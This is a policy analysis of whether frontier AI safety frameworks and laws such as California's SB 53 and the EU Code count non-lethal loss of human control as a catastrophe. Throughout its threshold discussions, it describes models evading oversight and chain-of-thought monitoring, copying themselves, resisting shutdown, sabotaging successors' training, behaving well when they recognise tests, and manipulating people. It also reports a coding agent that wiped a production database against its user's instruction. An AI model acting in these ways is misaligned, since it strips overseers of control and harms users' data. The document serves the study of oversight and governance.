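# Why frontier AI safety frameworks count deaths and dollars but not non-lethal loss of human control

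## What is a frontier safety framework, and what does losing human control mean?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company publicly sets out which dangers it tests its most advanced models for, and what it does when a model comes close to them. The first appeared in 2023, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since built rules around such documents. Companies and lawmakers mostly describe the catastrophes they want to prevent in deaths and dollars. Some researchers also worry that people could lose the ability to steer AI systems, or their own societies, possibly without anyone dying or getting poorer. Several frameworks do call for a response to abilities that would help a model escape its operators, without requiring a death toll. Whether they could count the loss of control itself as an outcome depends on what their thresholds measure and what "control"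 means, and people use both "threshold" and "control" loosely.

### How a framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Around the same time, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories still without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic released four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and METR's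 *Published company policies* lists a later one, version 3.4.

A company first names a danger, such as that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It then works out a threat model, the path by which the model's ability would lead to damage. Next it sets a threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes possible, and tests the model against it, typically before release and often during training. If the model gets close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more tightly, since a thief who copies them can run the model, and it restricts what users can get the model to do.

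*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, calls these promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical or biological weapon, then the company tightens security and monitors use in real time. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

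The European Union has a version of the same loop in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to identify a risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, and if it isn't, to add safeguards and start over. These steps are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute's online copy), which applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

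Frameworks depend on tests to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had done so, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues add that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The five leading companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or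 a clear account of who makes decisions.

### Harms, capabilities, risks and incidents

"Threshold" can mean several things in this field, and arguments about what frameworks leave out often go wrong because people use the word in different senses. The table distinguishes four terms. Its aviation example is a real rule from US regulators, cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The other examples are simplified illustrations.

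| Term | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | How bad an outcome must be to count as severe or catastrophic | An outcome is catastrophic if it kills a thousand people |
| Capability threshold | The level of model ability that triggers safeguards, whether or not any harm has occurred | The model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon |
| Risk threshold | The highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour |
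| Incident trigger | The condition under which a company must report an event to an authority | A model has copied itself to a server outside the company |

In principle, the capability threshold follows from the risk threshold, which follows from the harm definition. Somebody first decides which harms matter and how large they have to be, then adds a maximum probability to get a risk threshold. To set the capability threshold, Koessler and colleagues propose working backwards through a risk model, a map of the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, to find the ability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

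They would let companies rely mainly on capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions, because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, while testing what a model can do is at least feasible. Other industries set numerical risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from any one plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk threshold.

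An incident trigger, by contrast, applies only after something has happened. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the testing organisation Apollo Research point out that these include loss of control. Which cases qualify depends on the exact terms of the law.

A company can therefore have a capability threshold for loss of control without having a definition of harm that loss of control would ever meet. The company tests whether a model could evade oversight or copy itself, which doesn't involve counting deaths. But if threat models start from a list of harms that contains only deaths and financial damage, nobody has a reason to look for the abilities that would lead to a non-lethal loss of control. The format doesn't require such a narrow list. Koessler and colleagues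 allow severity to refer to an event, such as a successful cyberattack, as well as to a number of victims, so a limit on the probability of losing control would be a valid risk threshold if someone specified which event they meant.

### Who loses control, and over what

Model-level loss of control, the narrowest meaning, occurs when the operators of a single AI system can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) defines loss of control this way, as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results.

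Societal loss of control, by contrast, means that people collectively can no longer steer or reverse the decisions that shape their lives. This can happen even if every AI system works as intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a method from safety engineering that examines how the parts of a system interact, because accidents often happen when no part is broken. They stress that the whole system could end up in a dangerous state even if each AI operates exactly as its makers trained it.

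Gradual disempowerment is the usual name for societal loss of control that happens step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. The name comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) briefly describes how people might depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them, lose control over infrastructure, or cannot agree to switch the systems off.

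Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain control over everyone else, so some humans still have control but most people lose it. The group presumably needs AI that obeys it, so engineering the model well offers no protection and might even help the group. The EU Code lists power concentration as an example of a risk that companies should consider, but not as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

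Any of these may or may not last. An outcome is locked in if it is very unlikely ever to be reversed. Lock-in is best understood as a property of the outcome, separate from who lost control to whom. Engineers may shut down a runaway model the same day, and a regime that took power with the help of AI may fall after eight years, but either situation could also become locked in. Gruetzemacher notes that an irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction, since it could instead leave humanity marginalised or in a dystopia indefinitely. The EU Code also lists difficulty of reversal as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, but it doesn't specify how long is too long.

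Writers also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm. Safety engineers distinguish losses, the outcomes they want to prevent, from hazards, the states of a system that can lead to losses. Barrett and colleagues find that most writers treat loss of control as a hazard, which matters because of what it may lead to. A minority view, which they attribute to Gomez, is that losing control is a harm in its own right, alongside death and financial loss.

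If loss of control is only a hazard, a capability threshold is the right place for it, and defining harm in deaths and dollars may be adequate. If it is itself a harm, that definition misses it when it occurs without deaths or financial losses. Barrett and colleagues report that Gomez considers it a harm because losing control over an AI harms people psychologically. That seems a weak basis for calling a society's loss of control a harm, since people might lose control of their institutions and feel fine. A stronger argument would have to rest on the value of self-government itself.

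### Two consensus definitions

Stix and colleagues searched the literature for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none. They settled on two that had emerged from broad consultation, one in the EU Code and one in the International AI Safety Report. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first edition of the Report, from January 2025, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

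The two definitions differ widely. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as a small loss of control under the EU definition, because the user plainly failed to direct the system reliably. The Report's definition requires something far more drastic and excludes the episode, because the agent was easy to bring back under control.

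The Report's second edition, published in February 2026, still defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, but now specifies that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had found it unclear whether the earlier definition covered the first of these cases. The new one does, so it is somewhat wider than the old one, or at least clearer, and no reading of it requires the loss to be permanent.

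The revision kept the word "anyone", which matters more here than what changed. If a small group controls the systems, then somebody controls them, so even complete concentration of power falls outside the definition. Bengio and colleagues also exclude gradual disempowerment. In a footnote, they limit their chapter to "active" loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control by their own behaviour. They set aside the "passive" kind, where people come to rely on AI for important decisions and stop being in charge, and refer readers to a chapter on human autonomy that partly covers similar scenarios.

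That chapter deals mainly with individuals. It describes clinicians who became about 6 percent worse at spotting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. It also describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who left wrong AI suggestions uncorrected more often when correcting them took extra effort. These findings are relevant to whether a society could take its decisions back from AI, but they are about individuals doing single tasks, and nobody can simply add them up.

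Other authors draw the boundary differently. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition word for word and counts gradual disempowerment as an "accidental" loss of control under it. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature. So even people who quote the same definition disagree about whether it covers a society that has slowly handed its decisions over to AI.

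### The test case

Over fifteen years, AI systems in a hypothetical country come to make nearly all decisions on budgets, credit, procurement and policing. Each system works as its operators intend. Incomes rise and nobody is killed. Elections continue, but voters can no longer reverse any of this, whichever party they choose. Later sections score this case on each measure.

Under the EU definition, the country has not lost control, because the operators of any one model can still direct it, retrain it or turn it off. The case meets part of the Report's definition, since regaining control would be extremely costly at best. But some ministry or bank is responsible for every system, so it is hard to argue that the systems are outside anyone's control, and the footnote on passive loss of control leaves little doubt that the case does not qualify. A reader who follows Gruetzemacher would still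 count it as a loss of control.

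## What do company frameworks count as a catastrophe, and where does loss of control come in?

Nobody in the hypothetical country dies or loses money, so a framework that defines catastrophe by a number of deaths or dollars will not count what happens there as one. Anthropic has dropped the figures it started with, and Google gives none. OpenAI maintains two documents, and the dollar threshold in one is hundreds of times the threshold in the other. Most of the leading companies address loss of control, but they treat it as an ability a model might have and include it among the abilities they test for.

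### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI's first definition, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), describes a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". This includes existential risk but is not limited to it.

The second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm more exactly: either thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work handle smaller harms. The definition no longer includes the clause about existential risk. Someone who believes that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out could have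 read the 2023 wording as covering a permanent loss of control, but it is hard to read the 2025 wording that way.

OpenAI also sets a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with the law in California and the EU. The risks it covers include those where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures come from California's law. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently, and in its announcement OpenAI (2026) calls that older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in losses would therefore meet the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

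OpenAI's governance framework is also looser. It covers risks of severe harm, "including" cases with 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Read literally, the figures are examples, so a harm without casualties could qualify too. But the phrase "a single incident" suggests that OpenAI has a discrete event in mind, and a loss of control that builds up over fifteen years of ordinary budget decisions would not be one.

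The 2025 definition may not last much longer. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, looked as if it might reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI was therefore rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans for monitoring, alignment and security during training but doesn't mention a new definition of harm. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold, and the company was still using the 2025 version of the framework.

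Anthropic started with a definition much like OpenAI's. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, described catastrophe as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes these figures. In a footnote, Anthropic says that by catastrophic risk it broadly means the gravest damage advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It adds that it uses the term in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and addresses figures set by law in separate compliance documents. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

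Of the three leading companies' definitions, only Anthropic's clearly allows for a catastrophe without deaths. But outsiders can't tell whether a given event would qualify, because Anthropic doesn't specify what makes a destabilisation fundamental. One row of the policy also still implies a rough death count, since its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of Covid-19, or worse.

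Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, gives no number for how much harm counts. It distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm and attaches different procedures to each. Version 3.1, published in April, has a new glossary that covers terms such as alert thresholds and safety cases but defines neither of those two words. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Because the framework states no size of harm, its list of dangers determines which risks it covers: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or evade oversight.

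The other large American developers split along similar lines in the frameworks they published in 2025. xAI focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Meta set no numerical threshold. It described catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, but had no category for loss of control. Microsoft and Amazon also set no numerical threshold, and both listed abilities to watch for, including an AI system's ability to do AI research on its own. Any of these companies may have revised its wording since, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do.

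The best-known Chinese framework comes from a research laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It lists loss of control as a separate category from misuse, accidents and systemic risks, and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings for "red lines" that developers should not cross.

| Framework | Deaths or injuries | Money | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
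| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | "Many individuals" dead or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes existential risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Figures are examples and refer to a single incident |
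| Anthropic, version 1.0, 2023 | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Figures are examples of large-scale devastation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | No figure | No figure | Existential threats, destabilised global systems |
| Google, version 3.1, 2026 | No figure | No figure | "Severe" and "significant" harm, with no definition |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 dead | Over $1 billion | From weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure |
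| Meta, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | No figure | No figure | A list of dangerous abilities |

The complaint that companies count only deaths and dollars is accurate for OpenAI's main policy and xAI's 2025 framework, and it was roughly accurate for Anthropic in 2023. The other companies haven't defined catastrophe, and the dangers they list are mostly ones that kill people or break things.

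### OpenAI's five criteria, and which of them exclude slow harm

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses what to track. Under the 2025 policy an ability becomes a "tracked category", with thresholds that can hold up a release, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
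2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm in question would be severe in the sense defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

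Because of the "or" in the fifth criterion, a slow harm can meet it if the harm can't be undone. It excludes slow harms that people could still repair, which seems reasonable if the aim is to find risks that need action in advance. But someone has to show beforehand that there will be no remedy, which is hard with a gradual process because at each point there appears to be time left to change course. Gradual disempowerment could therefore meet the criterion in theory but would have difficulty meeting it in practice.

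The third criterion, severity, is a much clearer obstacle. OpenAI's definition excludes any loss of control in which nobody dies and the economy grows, even a permanent one.

The second would probably exclude it too. OpenAI tests a model, usually before release, but whether a society can still take back its decisions from AI depends on how many ministries, banks and courts have handed work to it, whether they kept staff who could do that work, and what the law allows. None of this is a property of the model, so testing the model's abilities would not closely track it.

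The fourth criterion is arguable, because people have lost control of their governments many times without AI. But OpenAI compares outcomes as described, including who causes them and at what cost, and a country where machines make nearly all official decisions would have been impossible in 2021.

So deleting the word "instantaneous" would change very little. To fix the problem, OpenAI would have to widen its definition of severe harm and accept evidence about how people use models as well as what models can do.

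### Loss of control as something a model can do

In 2023 OpenAI tracked a category called model autonomy. A model reached the top level, "Critical", if it could survive and copy itself in the wild at a profit with minimal instruction, escape despite the security measures of the time, or do AI research with no human involvement. OpenAI's stated reason was that such a model would be very difficult to control. It promised to stop developing any model that still scored Critical after safeguards. Neither the rating nor the promise depended on the model having hurt anyone.

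The 2025 version split up the category. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, but autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction) became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which don't by themselves hold up a release. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough.

The description of replication changed as well. A model must now be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, and also to commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the ability to replicate is no longer enough without the ability to cause harm on that scale. A model that could only escape and keep running unnoticed on rented servers would have counted as Critical in 2023 but doesn't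 fit the 2025 description.

The main policy still covers human control under self-improvement. A model is Critical in this category if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its stated reason is that new abilities could appear faster than its oversight can handle, with "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself".

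Loss of control gets its own heading in the 2026 governance framework. OpenAI adopts the EU Code's definition there, and also includes conduct by a model acting on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The framework has three tiers:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where someone prompts it to.
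- At tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test. This includes monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitors can no longer reliably detect that it is evading human control, or rule this out.

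One example OpenAI gives of tier 3 is a model that can acquire resources while people are actively trying to stop it. These tiers come closer to measuring control than most thresholds do, because tier 3 depends on the people watching a model as well as on the model itself. Better monitoring could move a model down a tier even if the model stayed the same. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

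Google has one threshold of this kind. A model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness (the ability to find and use relevant details about its setting) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including for high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable.

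Google files this under "tracked" capability levels, which it reserves for significant but not severe harm. It associates severe harm only with the next stage, when models greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research. This scheme closely follows the hazard view of loss of control, because it treats a model that might significantly undermine human control as an early stage of a problem that could become severe later.

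On the higher levels, though, Google's reasoning goes beyond the control of one model. It warns that the theft of a model that speeds up AI research could have long-lasting effects on "society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI models". In the glossary, it describes the whole category as the risk that models reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. This is a lasting loss of collective control, but Google again treats it as a factor that makes severe harm more likely by several routes. The thresholds measure the pace and automation of research, not how well society is managing AI risks.

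Anthropic takes a different approach in its row on "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The row covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, and possibly later in governments.

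Two features of this row are unusual. The harm is an irreversible increase in risk, so the threshold is met before any catastrophe, and possibly without one. The test also includes heavy reliance on AI. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold", and this threshold depends on both, so the same model could fall below it in a laboratory and above it in a finance ministry. No other threshold in the three leading companies' frameworks depends so directly on how much people have handed over to AI.

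Once a system meets the description, Anthropic thinks the developer should make a strong argument that the system will not commit such sabotage. Evidence could include tests showing that the model couldn't sabotage anything unnoticed, close monitoring, and signs that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard itself but offers no guarantee, and its policy as a whole has become less binding. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the industry should do, arguing that a developer who pauses alone may just leave the field to less careful ones.

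Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies this row to real models. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also admits that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. This kind of judgement is getting harder. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective assessment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

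The row on automated research comes closest to covering power concentration. It applies to AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as such fields, but for now it tests only for AI research. Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and the faster pace looks likely to last.

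At that point a developer should be able to argue, among other things, that even malicious insiders with full access could not do much more catastrophic harm with the models. Anthropic thinks this will probably require controls on everyone in the company, including its chief executive. Few other provisions in these frameworks guard against the people who own the AI. Whether this one covers a quiet seizure of power depends on whether that counts as catastrophic harm. It wouldn't have counted under the old figures, but it might under the new footnote if it destabilised enough of the world.

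xAI chose the easiest measure to check. In its 2025 framework it tied loss of control to MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and counts how often it lies. xAI undertook to release only models that lied in fewer than half of these cases. A number like this at least tells outsiders what the company has promised, and the frameworks contain few of them. But a model could lie 49 percent of the time and pass. The test also says little about whether a model would resist its operators, since a model that lies because a user leans on it is arguably too obedient, and one that was planning something could recognise the test and behave.

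Thresholds of this kind can make a company act before anyone is hurt. In August 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face and the first signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also tightened monitoring, which it estimated took about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models. If its safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Nobody had died, and OpenAI didn't need to show that anyone would. But the threshold was formally for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention the exploratory tiers for loss of control.

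All these thresholds concern how a model could escape the control of the people in charge of it. A model that never deceives anyone, never copies itself and always accepts shutdown would trigger none of them, yet people could still hand over so much to it that they are no longer in control. The ability to shut a system down is worth less if doing so also stops pensions, tax collection and policing. Conversely, a model could reach OpenAI's tier 3 in a sealed laboratory while nothing changes outside it. The thresholds are therefore a reasonable early warning of model-level loss of control but a poor indicator of societal loss of control, where the model's behaviour may never be the problem.

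### Harmful manipulation

One category in the frameworks, manipulation, directly concerns people's judgement. A model could manipulate millions of people without killing any of them, and a public that forms its opinions under manipulation has lost some control over its decisions even if elections still take place.

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a four-level scale for persuasion. At the lowest level, a model's writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At Medium, it was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At High, the model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect elections. At Critical, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium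 or lower after safeguards, so in principle a threat to elections was enough to block a release, even without casualties. This was perhaps the closest that any of these companies' thresholds has come to covering societal loss of control.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and didn't make it a research category either. It argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Under other policies, OpenAI still forbids using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

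The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI, and he reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended bringing the category back, at least for research. His logic seems right. A biological attack also calls for a response from society, through vaccines and hospitals, yet OpenAI tracks that risk. The difference between the two cases is the definition of severe harm, which OpenAI wrote itself.

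The category returned in 2026, in the governance framework, presumably because the EU Code obliges signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI now describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, but sets no levels comparable to those of 2023. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring for misuse after release may work better than testing models beforehand. This is a fair point about influence campaigns, because their effects depend heavily on who runs them and how widely they spread.

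Google does have a threshold, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, and if this can reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale", which Google doesn't quantify. The category covers only misuse by people, so it excludes a model that manipulates users for its own purposes.

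Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of such models, partly because it believes that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion rests on similar reasoning, which is sensible for many risks because slow problems usually leave time to react. The reasoning fits manipulation less well, because society's defences depend on people noticing that something is wrong and agreeing on what to do, and successful manipulation would impair their ability to do both.

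Google DeepMind has also tried to measure manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first recorded each participant's attitude to a topic. They then randomly assigned participants to a comparison group without AI, a conversation with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a conversation with a model given no such instruction. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on them, and explained the experiment. For finance, participants made choices in simulated investment scenarios, and for health, the researchers tracked which dietary supplements participants preferred.

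The researchers measured how often a model changed people's minds and how often it tried manipulative tactics. Models used such tactics most when researchers explicitly told them to. They were least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics. Success in one field didn't predict success in another, so a company can't rely on comparing a single manipulation score with a threshold. It would need a separate test for each field that matters, and results about money and vitamins may not apply to politics. King adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and that the team is still working out how to run ethical studies on deeply held personal beliefs.

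The studies weaken one excuse for leaving out non-lethal harms, which is that nobody can test for them. Researchers can measure whether a model shifts beliefs, using control groups and large samples, and Google used these methods on Gemini 3 Pro. But they can't yet predict the effect on a whole country from the effect on individuals. A model that moved one voter in a hundred would show only a small effect in an experiment, yet it could still decide a close election if everyone used it. Google's threshold requires somebody to judge when many small shifts add up to severe harm, and the experiments don't establish where that point is.

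### How the test case scores

OpenAI's 2025 definition excludes the country because it has no casualties and its incomes are rising. The figures in xAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's original policy also exclude it. The 2026 governance framework is a little more flexible because its numbers are only examples, but the country fits none of its four categories. Nobody is attacking anything or building weapons, the voters haven't been deceived, and the operators can still shut down every model.

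Anthropic's current footnote gives a less certain answer. One country is not a global system, and this country is very stable. If the same thing happened in every country, "existential threats" might cover it, depending on whether an existential threat has to involve extinction. Google's framework doesn't settle whether the case counts, because "severe" is too vague.

The country's AI systems can run a national budget, so they would probably cross several of the capability thresholds. The companies would then add security and monitoring to prevent theft and keep the models obedient. But the models in the test case are already obedient, so a company could follow its framework fully and leave the voters no better off.

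Anthropic's row on high-stakes settings is the most interesting fit. The country relies heavily on its AI systems, and they have access to about as many sensitive assets as a state has. The row could easily apply if the systems also had a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The developer would then have to argue that the systems won't commit sabotage. That argument would be correct in this case, and the systems would stay in place.

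## What do laws count as a catastrophe, and would the incidents of 2026 qualify?

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's governance framework come from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York treat a model's escape from control as something that could lead to a catastrophe, but count it as one only if it causes deaths, injuries or property losses. The EU requires companies to assess loss of control in every case, though most of its criteria for an incident still require some other harm.

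### SB 53, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), to give SB 53 its full name, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has to meet all of the following conditions:

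- There is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying the model will materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is large enough: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the cost in damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

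SB 53's definition therefore reflects the hazard view of loss of control, because it lists evading control as a route to harm. Suppose a model copies itself to rented servers and its developer can't get it back. Under SB 53 this is not in itself a catastrophe, but it matters if it creates a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, even if nobody has died yet. A cautious developer might decide that any powerful model at large poses such a risk, while one who was confident that the model would stay inactive could decide that it doesn't, and the definition doesn't clearly rule that out.

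As in OpenAI's governance framework, the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. The financial threshold covers both tangible and intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. It also excludes losing a say over public decisions, because that isn't property.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a president used AI to take over decisions that Congress or the courts used to make, and found a lawful way to do it, SB 53 would not apply even if the other conditions held. That exclusion may be unavoidable in a state law, since California can't regulate the federal government. But people who can take over a government can often also change what is lawful.

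A separate list sets out the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

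The loss-of-control trigger requires an injury, though one injured person is enough. The Act never defines loss of control. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $500 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the company would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described above.

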